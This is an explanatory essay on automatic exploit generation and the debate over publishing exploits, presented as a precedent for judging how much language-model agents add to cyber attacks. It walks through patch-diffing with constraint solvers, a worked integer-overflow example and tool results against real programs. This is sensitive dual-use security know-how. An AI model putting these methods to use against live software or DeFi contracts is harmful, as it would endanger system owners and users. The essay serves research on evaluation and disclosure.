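# Automatic exploit generation and its disclosure debate as a precedent for measuring the cyber-offence uplift of language model agents

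## Exploits, fixes and blockchain transactions: the background

Automatic exploit generation is the use of software to build working attacks on other software. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do something its owner did not intend. An exploit is an input, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to produce a harmful effect. Specialists long wrote exploits by hand, but from 2008 researchers published systems that could produce some of them automatically. An argument followed about whether anyone should release such exploits or the tools that produce them. Agents built on language models now do related work by other means, sometimes from very little evidence. *TxRay* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can start from the identifier of a single blockchain transaction in which an attack took place. Researchers use the term "uplift"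 for how much such agents add to what an attacker could already do. Uplift is hard to measure, and the older work on exploit generation offers a precedent.

### From a bug to a working exploit

CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of software flaws, defines a vulnerability on its guidance page *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". These include bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems as well as mistakes in code. NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly defines the term as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. Under either definition, a mistake in a program is a vulnerability only if somebody could exploit it, and a great many mistakes cannot be exploited.

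*Automatic Exploit Generation*, a Carnegie Mellon team's overview of the field as it stood in 2013, includes figures on how many bugs are exploitable. The team ran the 1,168 programs in one directory of the Debian Linux system on crude test inputs, a technique called fuzzing. Thirteen minutes of fuzzing produced 756 crashes, which the team traced to 52 distinct bugs in 29 programs. Checking by hand, they found that five of the bugs would let an attacker take control of the program. Their exploit generator, Mayhem, built working exploits for four of the five, taking between half a second and 28 seconds for each. In a larger search of the same directory, the team had found more than 13,000 bugs by the time of writing, of which more than 150 were exploitable.

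A crash shows that a program has reached a state its author did not plan for. The processor keeps a pointer to the next instruction, and to take control, an attacker must gain control of that pointer and direct it to a computation of their choosing. Many bugs don't allow this. The team's example is a program that writes twelve bytes into a space declared as eleven, which is an error in C but unlikely to be exploitable because most compilers leave spare bytes after the space. Operating systems also add defences, such as randomising memory locations, so an exploit that succeeds on an unprotected machine may only cause a crash on a protected one.

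This is why a working exploit is strong evidence that a bug is exploitable. The Carnegie Mellon team calls its tool sound but incomplete, meaning that any bug it produces an exploit for is exploitable, but it misses some exploitable bugs. A failure therefore doesn't show that a bug is unexploitable, and the reason for it can be trivial. The team found that a single superfluous constraint in a formula had stopped Mayhem from exploiting the one exploitable bug it missed, and with the constraint removed, generating the exploit took less than five seconds.

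A success check, which papers often call an oracle, is the automatic test that decides whether an exploit worked. What a success proves depends on this test. In the Debian experiment, success meant taking control of the program. For that experiment, the team set aside whether an attacker would have a reason to target the program and whether the operating system's defences would have stopped the attack.

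A proof of concept, or PoC, is a runnable demonstration that someone can exploit a vulnerability, usually in a test environment. CERT/CC publishes a selection, *PoC Exploits*, to help people identify, test and protect vulnerable systems. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also presented exploit generation as a defensive tool. The bug tracker for Ubuntu Linux listed more than 103,000 open bugs in January 2013, and a developer who has a working exploit knows which bug to fix first. But the researchers acknowledged that anything that cuts the time and effort of writing exploits could also affect a nation's offensive capabilities. For the worked example in their article, they chose a program outside the attack surface (the channels through which an attacker can reach a system) so that printing the exploit would do little damage.

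### From discovery to installation

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a flaw into six phases. Someone discovers the vulnerability. That person, or someone acting for them, reports it to the vendor (whoever maintains the software) or to a third-party coordinator. The recipient confirms that the report is accurate and ranks it against other reports. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch. The flaw and its remedy then become public, and finally the people who run the software install the fix. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw and publishing the details later, by agreement or at a deadline. CERT/CC notes elsewhere that phases sometimes happen out of order or recur, for instance when several recipients each have to validate the same report.

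Systems remain vulnerable between the publication of a fix and its installation. During this period an attacker can read the advisory, and can often compare the patched program with the old one to see what changed. A vulnerability that is public but not yet fixed everywhere is called a one-day (VulnCheck's *Knowledge Base*, a security company's glossary, uses "N-day" for a known vulnerability).

A zero-day is a vulnerability not yet known to those who must fix it, though people use the word loosely. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* separates three meanings. In the US government process for handling undisclosed flaws, a zero-day is a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. Others use the word for a flaw that the public learns of before the vendor does, and others for one that the public learns of before a fix exists, whether or not the vendor knew. The vendor's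 ignorance is the useful criterion for comparing exploit tools, because it usually means that the tool had no advisory or patch to work from. A tool that succeeds against a one-day may have relied heavily on both.

Some flaws never reach the last phase because the vendor has ended support for the product or no longer exists, or because the operator has decided never to install the fix. CERT/CC calls these "forever day" vulnerabilities. It says a coordinator may choose to publish anyway when no vendor is left. The remaining defence is usually to retire or isolate the affected systems, which their operators can do only if they know about the flaw.

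### Smart contracts and their public record

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share and extend one block at a time. On Ethereum and compatible chains, the record also holds programs. *Introduction to smart contracts*, from Ethereum's developer documentation, describes a smart contract as a program, together with its data, at a specific address on the chain. The contract can hold a balance, and users interact with it by sending transactions that run one of its functions. These interactions are irreversible. The documentation borrows a comparison with a vending machine, which always dispenses the snack when given the right coins and button press, without a clerk.

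Anyone can deploy a contract, and contracts can call one another. Developers have combined them into exchanges and lending services, known as decentralised finance (DeFi). A flaw in this code directly exposes the money it holds. Wang and colleagues put DeFi's reported losses to exploits at more than $15.75 billion within five years.

Outsiders can examine nearly all of this. The chain stores every contract's compiled code and every completed transaction, and each transaction has an identifier called a hash. Source code is available only where the developers have published it. The public record is not easy to read, and the non-technical *Introduction to smart contracts* on the same site says that raw transaction data suits applications and wallets better than people.

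Contracts run deterministically, so the same transaction applied to the same starting state always gives the same result. The chain's history is also public, so anyone can reconstruct its state at a past block and run transactions from there. Foundry's Anvil, a testing tool for developers, makes a copy of that state on an ordinary computer. A researcher can set the copy to the moment before an attack and try an exploit against the same contracts, holding the same balances, without moving money on the real chain. Conditions are harder to reproduce this exactly for ordinary software, where the result can depend on the compiler, the operating system version and which defences are switched on.

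A replay, which runs the attacker's recorded transactions again on a copy of the blockchain, requires no understanding of the flaw. Working out the cause can take specialists hours, as it did after the attack on Balancer, a decentralised exchange, on 3 November 2025. Wang and colleagues report that the malicious transactions began at 07:46 UTC and automatic monitors raised alerts within minutes, but an explanation of the mechanism did not arrive until 10:30. The earliest analyses had blamed faulty access control instead of the actual cause, a rounding error. Similar contracts elsewhere stayed exposed in the meantime. Trail of Bits, a security firm that worked with Balancer after the attack, puts the loss at more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

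Balancer could not stop the whole attack. FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025) quotes the exchange's statement that many of the affected pools, the contracts holding the funds that users trade against, had been running for years and "were outside the pause window". Pausing is also only a stopgap, because nobody can alter the code at an address after deployment. According to *Upgrading smart contracts*, also from Ethereum's documentation, this can make it impossible for developers to fix a vulnerable contract.

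A popular way to make a contract upgradeable is to have users send their transactions to a proxy, a contract that stores the data and forwards each request to a second contract containing the program's logic. To upgrade, the developers deploy a new logic contract and point the proxy to it. If a contract is not upgradeable, they have to deploy a replacement, move the data across and persuade users to switch. Some upgradeable contracts have a timelock, a compulsory delay that lets users withdraw if they distrust a planned change, but it also delays urgent fixes.

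Few Ethereum contracts are built to be upgraded. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined more than 44 million contracts and classed 3 per cent as upgradeable. Developers had upgraded only 0.34 per cent of those. These figures count every contract equally, regardless of how much money it holds. About 90 per cent of the contracts had recorded a single transaction, typically their own creation, so the few that hold large sums may be different. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) found a higher rate of upgrades, though 91.7 per cent of the 1,660 proxy contracts in existing datasets had never had one. Many of these contracts may never have needed an upgrade, so the lack of one does not show that a fix was impossible.

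A flaw in a contract that nobody can change or pause is close to a forever day. A fix to an upgradeable contract reaches all its users at once, unlike a patch to ordinary software, because they all call the same address. Copies of the flawed code at other addresses still need separate fixes.

### Language model agents

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent as a model with access to tools, such as memory, a web browser or a computer interface, set up so that it can plan, reason and use those tools repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. "Scaffolding" is the usual word for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that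 the important difference from earlier generative models is that agents can act directly on the systems they connect to. It also reports that new models have abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent, and it lists harder tests of offensive cyber ability among its research priorities.

An agent developing an exploit might call one tool to fetch a transaction's public record and another to fetch a contract's code. It then drafts a test, runs it on a local copy of the chain, reads the error message and tries again, until a success check passes or its budget runs out. Classic exploit generators instead express in logic what counts as exploiting a program, follow a path through its instructions, and use a constraint solver to find an input that satisfies the resulting formula. If the formula describes the program correctly, that input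 is guaranteed to be an exploit.

An agent's exploit has no such derivation behind it, so its value as evidence depends more on the success check. It also depends on whether the test was contaminated, meaning that answers reached the model through its training data or through its tools during the test. Unlike a constraint solver, a language model may have read a published report of the attack it is asked to rebuild. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists contamination among the reasons why many common evaluations give limited insight into real-world performance.

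Researchers who built exploit generators had to judge what a working exploit proves and whether to publish it, and evaluators of agents now face the same decisions. When an agent recreates a past attack on a copy of a blockchain, they have to decide whether it has shown a new offensive ability or has only made quick use of evidence that a competent analyst could also have used. They also have to decide how much of the exploit, the agent and the method to release, sometimes while contracts with the same flaw still hold money and nobody can patch them. The older field's answers may not all apply to agents.

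## What automatic exploit generation showed

To generate exploits automatically, researchers first needed a definition of an exploit that a computer could check. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues took theirs from program verification, a branch of computer science that normally tries to prove that no input can make software break a stated rule. Exploit generation uses the same techniques to search for an input that breaks the rule.

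The team worked on patch-based exploit generation, which means comparing the old version of a program with the fixed version to derive an exploit for the old one. They assumed the attacker has both versions in compiled form but no description of the flaw.

### A worked example

The rule is a safety policy, a test of the program's variables and memory that returns "safe" or "unsafe" at each step. An exploit is any input that brings the program to an unsafe state. If P is the old program, P′ the fixed one and φ the policy, the task is to find an input x such that φ(P(x)) = unsafe while φ(P′(x)) = safe. The definition leaves the attacker's aim open, so a crash, a leaked file and a complete takeover all count if the policy classes them as unsafe. This suits an attacker who has only the patch, because the possible kinds of harm depend on the flaw, which the attacker does not yet know.

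The team's running example is a seven-line program based on a real vulnerability in Internet Explorer. It takes a whole number from the user, adds 2 if the number is even or 3 if it is odd, and resizes a block of memory to that many bytes. The program stores numbers in 32 bits, so the largest it can hold is 2³² − 1, or 4,294,967,295, and any larger sum starts again from zero. An input of 10 gives a block of 12 bytes, but an input of 4,294,967,294 gives a block of zero bytes. The program then goes on using that block, which makes it crash or, at worst, lets an attacker take control of it.

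Only the inputs 2³² − 3, 2³² − 2 and 2³² − 1 cause this. The fix adds one check, just before the program resizes the block, that the sum is larger than the input. The check fails exactly when the sum wraps, so the inputs that fail it are the ones that were unsafe in the old program. Someone who finds the check can work out where the flaw was and how to trigger it.

The exploit generator does this by writing down the conditions for reaching the check and failing it. For the even branch there are three:

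- input mod 2 = 0
- s = (input + 2) mod 2³²
- not (s > input)

A constraint solver finds the only number that satisfies all three constraints, 4,294,967,294. The formula for the odd branch, which uses 3 instead of 2, gives the other two unsafe values. Random guessing would take about 1.4 billion tries on average to hit one of the three values, but a fuzzer that routinely tries the largest possible integer would succeed at once.

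At this point the solution is only a candidate. The tool that compares the two versions looks mainly at the form of the instructions, so it also reports changes that make no difference, such as "i > 10" rewritten as "i − 1 > 9". An input derived from such a change does no harm in the old program. The last step is to check whether the candidate works by running the old program on it while a monitor checks for a breach of the policy.

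### Five patched Microsoft programs

Brumley and colleagues tried the method on five vulnerabilities that Microsoft had patched, and produced an exploit for each. To their knowledge, nobody had published exploits for three of the five. The times below are for the fastest method on each program and include the time taken to compare the unpatched and patched versions.

| Component | Flaw | Effect of the exploit | Time (seconds) | Confirmation |
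|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASP.NET web request filter | Information disclosure | Reads protected files | 28 | By hand |
| Windows graphics interface | Integer overflow | Crash, later takeover | 119 | Monitor |
| PNG image handling | Buffer overflow | Crash, later takeover | 131 | Monitor |
| IGMP network protocol | Unchecked packet options | Freezes the system | 186 | By hand |
| Internet Explorer memory routine | Integer overflow | Crash, later takeover | 378 | Monitor |

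These times cover only the check that turned out to matter. The team assumed that an attacker could work on all the reported changes in parallel. They also estimated that an attacker who started with the least-altered functions would have tried the right check first in four cases and third in the other. They had to confirm two of the exploits by hand because they had no monitor for that kind of harm. For the three takeovers, they repeated the attack until the program's memory happened to be laid out as the exploit required. In a later paper, the same group does not count these as automatically generated takeovers.

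The hard part was choosing which routes through the program to include in the formula. In the toy program, a recorded run on the input 10 follows the even branch, and a formula built from that run can give only one of the three unsafe values. A formula covering both branches can give all three but is larger. The team tried both approaches and a combination that follows a recorded run part of the way, then covers every route from there to the check.

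A single recorded run was enough for three of the five programs. The team made each recording from a harmless input it supplied, such as a web page or a request from a server's log. For the PNG and IGMP flaws, only the mixed approach worked. The recorded PNG run included a checksum calculation, and no other input could satisfy the checksum along that route and still fail the new check. The formula for all routes exhausted the solver's memory. In the IGMP case, the solver handled 496 routes in 23 seconds but ran out of memory at 10,416.

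The method also fails when the patch adds no check, as when the vendor fixes the flaw by enlarging a block of memory so that long inputs fit. The researchers did not claim to handle every patch, but they argued that defenders should estimate attackers' abilities conservatively and so assume that anyone with a patch also has an exploit. An earlier study of Windows Update found that it took about 24 hours for 80 per cent of the observed addresses to check for a new patch. An exploit that takes minutes to build could reach many of those machines before the patch does. Language models can now work from patches too, without this kind of formula.

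### From a broken rule to a working attack

In *AEG* (2011), Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues defined an exploit more strictly, as an input that both violates memory safety and diverts the processor to code the attacker chooses. Their tool, also called AEG, combines the two conditions in one formula and solves it. It then runs the program on the solution and checks that a command shell opens, which would let an attacker control the computer. In the toy program, the input 4,294,967,294 meets only the first condition. To meet the second, an attacker would need to know what lies in memory beyond the undersized block.

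AEG needed the program's source code but no patch. It looked for bugs by symbolic execution, which runs a program on a symbol standing for any possible input and records the conditions that each branch imposes. A program with loops can have infinitely many paths through it, so the team restricted the search to inputs likely to trigger an exploitable bug, such as those long enough to overflow the program's largest block of memory. The team built AEG on KLEE, an existing symbolic execution tool that found only one of the exploitable bugs by itself.

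The team analysed 14 open-source projects and generated 16 exploits, averaging just under two minutes each. Two were for previously unknown vulnerabilities. The researchers had picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities. Their results table lists only the flaws that AEG exploited, so it gives no success rate. AEG produced ten of the exploits without hints. For five more, the user had to specify how a valid input begins or what it must contain, such as the "@" in an email address, and for the last the user had to supply a complete request. Only two of the 16 attacks worked over a network. The others required some existing access to the machine, including both attacks on unknown flaws, which the team conceded were "not terribly exciting" as attack scenarios.

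Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues removed the need for source code in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (2012). Their system, Mayhem, produced exploits for 29 compiled programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, taking from two seconds to nearly four hours. Two of the vulnerabilities were new. The team gave Mayhem an input that already caused a crash for ten of the programs, the start of a valid input for five, and only an input length for the other 14. The total of 29 therefore includes both finding bugs and turning known crashes into attacks. The starting input could determine whether Mayhem succeeded. In most of the six programs for which the team shortened the crashing input, removing a single character could stop Mayhem from finding the bug within the time limit.

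Avgerinos and colleagues also wrote that their research refuted the belief that untrained attackers would find it relatively difficult to discover and exploit new vulnerabilities. But the tool's developers ran it themselves in the experiments, so the results did not show what an untrained person could do with it.

Heelan attacked the claim in a blog post. Heelan had built an exploit generator for a master's thesis in 2009 and later wrote the doctoral thesis *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*. The post argued that the bugs AEG found were the kind that people already found by fuzzing and exploited with routine methods. In the most basic class at Immunity, the security company where Heelan worked, people who had never seen a debugger were writing exploits of similar quality within a couple of days. Heelan argued that setting up AEG would take about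 as much training, and that skilled attackers working on harder targets would gain nothing from it. Heelan added that the upheaval predicted after the 2008 patch paper had never come. This is one practitioner's observation, without a controlled comparison, but it identifies a gap in the 2011 paper, which did not measure what the same attackers could do without the tool.

### What a failure leaves open

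The Carnegie Mellon team's test on Debian Linux is more informative about failures because the researchers also checked each bug by hand. Mayhem exploited four of the five exploitable bugs. Five cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but the one failure shows that Mayhem could miss a bug the researchers knew was exploitable.

*Automatic Exploit Generation* connects this incompleteness with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide every non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program. An exploit generator therefore cannot be both sound and complete, and these tools are designed to be sound, so they miss some bugs.

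Soundness in practice also depends on the tool's description of the processor. The team kept finding errors for almost a year in its description of the instructions that shift bits left or right on Intel-type chips. A formula built on a faulty description could have a solution that does nothing to the real program. The final test run guards against this, but only for the machine and settings used in the test. Avgerinos and colleagues noted that even launching a program from a different folder can change its memory layout enough to break an exploit. They also wrote that most of the proof-of-concept exploits in popular advisories needed at least minor changes before they worked.

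A tool can fail to generate an exploit for many reasons even when the bug is exploitable. It may follow a path on which the bug is harmless, run out of memory or time, or reach an operating system function that its developers had not described to it. Mayhem had descriptions of about 30 Linux system calls and 12 Windows library calls. Simplifying the analysis can also rule out a working exploit. When a memory address depended on the user's input, the group's early tools fixed the address at one value to keep the formula manageable, and so missed 40 per cent of the known exploitable bugs in their test suite.

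When a solver reports that a formula has no solution, it has shown only that no input will work along the routes the formula covers, provided the formula describes them correctly. In the toy program, the formula for the even branch does not cover the two unsafe odd numbers. AEG classed a bug as non-exploitable if the combined formula had no solution. This is a reasonable way to decide when to move on to the next bug, but a developer should not use it to choose which bugs to leave unfixed, because an attacker may be able to exploit a bug that the tool could not. The tool's results therefore give only a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

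### Large programs, modern defences and a missing model

The researchers acknowledged that their tools were far from handling the targets that mattered most to attackers. *Automatic Exploit Generation* reported that, as of February 2013, such tools typically found buffer overflows (writes past the end of a block of memory) in programs the size of common Linux utilities. Most published exploits were for fairly simple bugs reached within a few thousand lines of execution. Mayhem generally could not handle large programs with bugs deep inside them, such as Internet Explorer and Adobe Reader, or programs that required a login and then several messages in the right order. The solver often stalled on hashes and similar functions.

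Mayhem was also limited by two modern operating system defences, which randomise memory locations and stop the processor from running code in memory that the program can write to. Mayhem included no method for defeating either, and Cha and colleagues expected them to protect systems against most of its exploits. Members of the group had built a separate tool, Q, that could adapt some exploits to both defences as they then existed, but the Mayhem experiments did not include it.

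Vanegue, Heelan and Rolles gave a more fundamental reason for pessimism in *SMT Solvers for Software Security* (2012). They argued that SMT solvers, the kind of constraint solver on which these systems rely, already worked well, but that the formulas given to them left out too much of the problem. Exploit generators of the time tracked only how the contents of each memory location and processor register depended on the user's input. The paper called this "restricted-model exploit generation".

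This knowledge is enough to detect unsafe arithmetic. In the toy program, whether the sum wraps round depends only on the input and a few instructions, and the formula includes them all. But what an attacker can do with the undersized block depends on which other blocks are near it in the heap, the area from which a program takes memory while it runs. That layout depends on what the program has requested and released before, much of which the formula leaves out. The slides from Vanegue and colleagues' talk show the same overflow in two runs. In one, there is a function pointer near the overflowing block, which an attacker could overwrite to redirect the program, and in the other there is not. Heelan (2012), in *SMT Solvers for Software Security (USENIX WOOT’12)*, a blog post about the paper, concluded that no amount of computing power or improvement in solvers could make up for information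 that the model lacked.

The three authors also doubted the templates that these systems used to turn control of a particular memory location into an attack. Improved defences had closed off most general-purpose techniques. Exploit writers increasingly relied on peculiarities of a single application, and often used one flaw to reveal where things were in memory before using another to take control. No exploit generator had attempted this. The authors thought that, even with better models, letting an expert guide the tool would probably be more useful than automating everything.

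In their later overview, the Carnegie Mellon researchers accepted that the pessimists were right about the difficulty of scaling up and the lack of exploits for some common types of bug. They were still optimistic because techniques that could analyse only a single function call eight years earlier could now find and exploit bugs in everyday programs. That is good evidence of progress on scale, but it doesn't address the objection about missing information. The two sides also disagreed more specifically about the heap. Avgerinos and colleagues had called extending AEG to heap overflows straightforward. Heelan replied that they had ignored the need to first discover ways of arranging the heap, which is hard to automate.

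### The Cyber Grand Challenge and Heelan's later work

In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest between machines. Communications of the ACM puts the budget at $55 million. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the programme's official page, more than 100 teams entered and seven reached the final. Working without human help on an isolated network, their systems had to find and patch flaws and find weaknesses in their opponents' software. The organisers had written the software for the contest and planted the bugs in it, so no system could draw on an earlier patch, advisory or exploit. The contest excluded prior knowledge more thoroughly than most tests of exploit generation, but its targets were artificial.

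Mayhem won the $2 million first prize for ForAllSecure, a company that had grown out of the Carnegie Mellon research, despite crashing more than halfway through the contest (Zurier, 2016, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*). The score combined protecting computers, finding vulnerabilities and keeping the software working, so the win does not directly measure how well Mayhem built exploits. The organisers of a leading contest for human hackers then invited Mayhem to compete. Mike Walker, the programme's manager, said that any result better than last place "would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

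Heelan returned to the subject that year for a doctorate and reviewed the contest systems. Heelan thought they shared a flaw with all earlier systems, including Heelan's own from 2009. They treated a crashing input as something a solver could convert into an exploit in one step. A human exploit writer usually starts from the crash, discards most of the original input and builds an attack in several stages. Heelan also found that almost all the systems still dealt with overflows on the stack, the area of memory that holds functions' return addresses. None dealt with web browsers or operating system kernels.

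Heelan's alternative divides the work into stages and solves each by guided trial and error, much as a fuzzer does. A 2018 paper covered only heap layout. The exploit writer leaves gaps in a partly finished exploit, and a program called SHRIKE searches for operations that put two blocks of memory the required distance apart. A 2019 system, Gollum, also built the rest of the exploit. Heelan gave it ten vulnerabilities in the PHP and Python interpreters. Gollum first assumes a convenient heap layout and checks whether that layout would lead to an exploit. It starts the slow search for a way to produce the layout only if the check succeeds.

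An expert can take over any stage for which no automatic method works. This makes the approach more practical than full automation, but a person may have done the hardest step of a finished exploit, and a count of exploits would not show this. Gollum did not have to find the vulnerabilities, and Heelan's research left kernels and randomised memory layouts to future work.

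## The published arguments about releasing working exploits

A team that has built an exploit generator can decide separately whether to publish the method, the program, the exploits and the names of the flawed software. The patch paper, AEG and Mayhem each disclosed a different combination of these. In 2008 Brumley and colleagues explained their method and described five exploits, all for flaws that Microsoft had already patched, but did not print the exploits themselves. The descriptions still revealed a lot. The one for the ASP.NET flaw explained which requests the old filter had let through, and a competent reader could probably have written the exploit by hand.

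In 2011 Avgerinos and colleagues printed, byte by byte, an exploit that their tool AEG had generated for iwconfig, a Linux program for wireless settings. The flaw it exploited had been publicly recorded since 2003. They also posted a video of the attack and put their full algorithms on a website. They named two programs with previously unknown flaws and gave their version numbers, but printed no exploit for either.

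*Automatic Exploit Generation*, the group's 2014 article, contains a complete exploit for its worked example, acpi_listen, a minor Debian utility that is not on the attack surface. Debian's testing version already had a fix. Mayhem had also produced zero-day exploits for media and network programs that attackers could reach. The article names four of these programs but prints none of the exploits.

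Two remarks in the same article weaken the case for calling the acpi_listen exploit harmless. The first is that a program outside the attack surface in one installation may be part of it in another. The second is that a recent flaw in PHP, a language used to build websites, involved the same unchecked copy into the same data structure. But the printed exploit depended on a fixed memory address and used a technique known for decades, so attackers can have learned little from it.

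The method also became public through a patent application, Avgerinos, Brumley and Cha's *Automated Exploit Generation* (2012), which the inventors assigned to Carnegie Mellon. A patent can restrict who sells a technique, but anyone can read the patent, and it is unlikely to deter criminals from using the technique.

### Assuming the worst about attackers

The 2008 paper's rule of estimating attackers' abilities conservatively led the researchers to conclude that staggered patch distribution had to be rethought. Vendors staggered patches over hours or days to avoid surges in traffic, which gave the first people to receive a patch an advantage over everyone still waiting for it. The Slammer worm had already shown that an attacker with an exploit could compromise most vulnerable machines in minutes.

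Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, drew attention to the paper in a 2008 post on Schneier on Security, *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches*. He commented briefly that the research was interesting and that exploits could be generated from patches. The post then gives a summary that appears to be the researchers' own, since it includes the words "We propose solutions". That summary concludes that "Microsoft should redesign Windows Update", so the demand is not good evidence of Schneier's own view.

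Practitioners mostly objected to the word "exploit". Halvar Flake, a reverse engineer who had developed a widely used tool for comparing programs, wrote in *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008) that the method triggers vulnerabilities but does not exploit them. The results could crash a process, but Flake refused to call that a compromise. Flake still thought the work was impressive, and expected it to succeed where the route to the flaw was fairly simple, the formulas were manageable and the program's state needed no complicated preparation.

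Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), a blog post from a security consultancy, divides the work into five steps:

1. Find the meaningful differences between the two versions.
2. Work out which values make the old code fail.
3. Build a file or network message that carries those values to the flawed function.
4. Turn the failure into control of the program.
5. Adapt the attack to different versions of the target.

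By the company's account, the 2008 tool automated only the second step, which usually takes a couple of minutes. The company had found the third step the hardest, and the fourth could take several days. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, raised a related doubt in *APEG* (2008), a message to a security mailing list. He could not tell how far the researchers had generated real attack input, because feeding data to a function through a debugger is much easier than getting it there over a network.

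The paper's definitions partly support this. When the target was a library (code that other programs call), an exploit could be a set of arguments for one of its functions, which an attacker might still have to find a way to deliver. But Flake went too far in saying that the results could only crash a process. The ASP.NET exploit read protected files, and triggering a flaw of that kind is enough to complete the attack. The team had also obtained three takeovers, though not fully automatically.

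Some of those who made these objections were still worried. Errata Security expected somebody to have a working exploit for a major flaw within 24 hours of the patch, and built such exploits itself a couple of times a month. It said the paper was no reason for readers to be more scared, because they should have been very scared already. Clausing (2008) called the result significant but the hype "over the top" in *More on automated exploit generation*, a note for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

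### The proposed changes to patching

Brumley and colleagues suggested three ways to remove the advantage of receiving a patch first, and listed problems with each. Vendors could obfuscate patches, so that comparing the old and new versions of a program turned up too many changes to sort through. They could send out encrypted patches and release a short decryption key once most computers had a copy. Or computers could pass patches to one another over a peer-to-peer network, which might reach everyone sooner.

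Flake thought obfuscating patches would make Microsoft's own debugging harder, probably slow programs down, and stop users from checking patches for back doors. Flake also expected attackers who learned to undo the obfuscation to keep quiet, so defenders would go on relying on a protection that no longer worked. Errata Security likewise expected an arms race, but thought obfuscation was worth considering for a few critical bugs.

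Flake thought encrypting patches was harmless but probably useless, because downloading was not what delayed most patches. *Monthly Patch Release Schedules*, a 2006 paper, cites figures that support this. In 2004, half of the vulnerable machines on the internet received a patch within 21 days of its release, and half of those on internal networks within 62 days. Removing a day's delay in distribution would have addressed the unfairness that the 2008 researchers had identified, since it would have protected people who installed patches at once, but it would have done little about the weeks that other machines went unpatched.

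Bambenek (2008) reported on the paper for SANS in *The Patch Window is Gone*, describing it as part of a long decline in the time between a patch and an exploit. Less than three weeks later, in *Defenses Against Automated Patch-Based Exploit Generation*, Bambenek (2008) returned to encrypted patches as one possible defence.

Microsoft's answer came from Roger Halbheer, one of its security advisers, in *Security Updates and Exploits*. The post does not name the paper, but Urs recommended the post as a very good response in *Shrinking patch windows hit by automated attacks*, on a Microsoft blog. Halbheer wrote that criminals were becoming more professional and faster "with or without this kind of technology". He called for better-quality updates, so that customers could install them sooner, and for vendors to share advice on managing patches. He did not discuss the proposal to change how Windows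 Update sent out updates.

The conservative rule is a good reason to plan for a capability that somebody has demonstrated, but a weaker reason to publish exploits. The 2008 paper argued its case about Windows Update without printing an exploit, and critics who already assumed that attackers were fast did not need one to be persuaded.

### Proof for vendors, defenders and other researchers

The researchers' main defensive argument was that a working exploit proves a bug deserves attention. But a developer can get this benefit privately, by running the generator or receiving an exploit with a bug report. Publication can add pressure when the vendor won't act. One reader of Schneier on Security recalled companies that had treated reports as a public relations problem, and described open disclosure as a "big stick" for making them patch. Researchers who supplied exploit code made the same argument,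 according to 6abc, a Philadelphia television station's website. They said it pressed companies to write patches and users to install them, and helped technicians study attacks. This argument is much weaker once a patch exists, as one did for all five flaws in the 2008 paper.

People who defend other companies' software can also need the details of a flaw. In 2003 a research group called Last Stage of Delirium found a flaw that allowed remote control of ordinary Windows computers, and refused to publish anything that would help others exploit it. The Errata Security post's author was then writing signatures, the patterns a security product uses to recognise an attack, and could not write one without knowing how the attack worked. The author's team first had to compare the patch with the old program and build its own exploit. Others did the same for malicious purposes, and the Blaster worm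 soon spread through the flaw. Withholding the details slowed this defender's work and did not prevent the worm, though it may have delayed it.

Avgerinos and colleagues proposed a more direct remedy. A generator could produce a set of exploits before any real attack, and some programs can write signatures automatically from such a set. AEG produced 3,265 variants of the iwconfig exploit in one hour. Defenders would need access to the generator or a private supply of its output, because a single exploit printed in a paper would not be enough.

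Other researchers also need a way to check the results. Aitel could not be certain about the 2008 experiments from the published descriptions, but the files and network messages themselves would have answered the question. The exploit printed in 2011 lets readers examine only one of the 16 successes, and only on a machine whose memory is laid out in the same way. To find out how often a generator fails, other researchers would need the program and a set of targets that its developers had not selected.

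### Skilled and unskilled attackers

Another argument for openness is that capable attackers will build the same tools anyway. In 2008 there was good evidence that they already had the underlying skill. Dale Peterson's *Automatic patch based exploit generation* (2008) called reversing patches "nothing new" and said it occupied many researchers around the second Tuesday of every month, when Microsoft releases its updates. CRN's trade press report *Hackers Develop Automated Exploits* put the usual delay between a patch and an exploit at one to three days. Bambenek told CRN that automation was the next logical step for attackers, but said the study would not be what led them to it, because attackers were thinking about the same problems as the researchers.

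Gunter Ollmann's *So Say We All* (2008), a post on a security company's research blog, gives an economic reason why attackers might not bother to build an automatic exploit generator. Ollmann reported that criminals paid high prices for exploits available within hours of a patch, and very little for those that arrived a day or two later. But a reliable generator would take skilled engineers a lot of effort to build and maintain, and the same engineers could already write exploits by hand fast enough to satisfy their employers. Ollmann thought such a tool was unlikely to change the threat much.

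The calculation changes if somebody else pays for the development. Ollmann expected criminals to build any commercial generator into their own products for one per cent of the cost. The claim that skilled attackers can manage without a published tool may well be true, but it does not cover people who could use a tool they could not have built.

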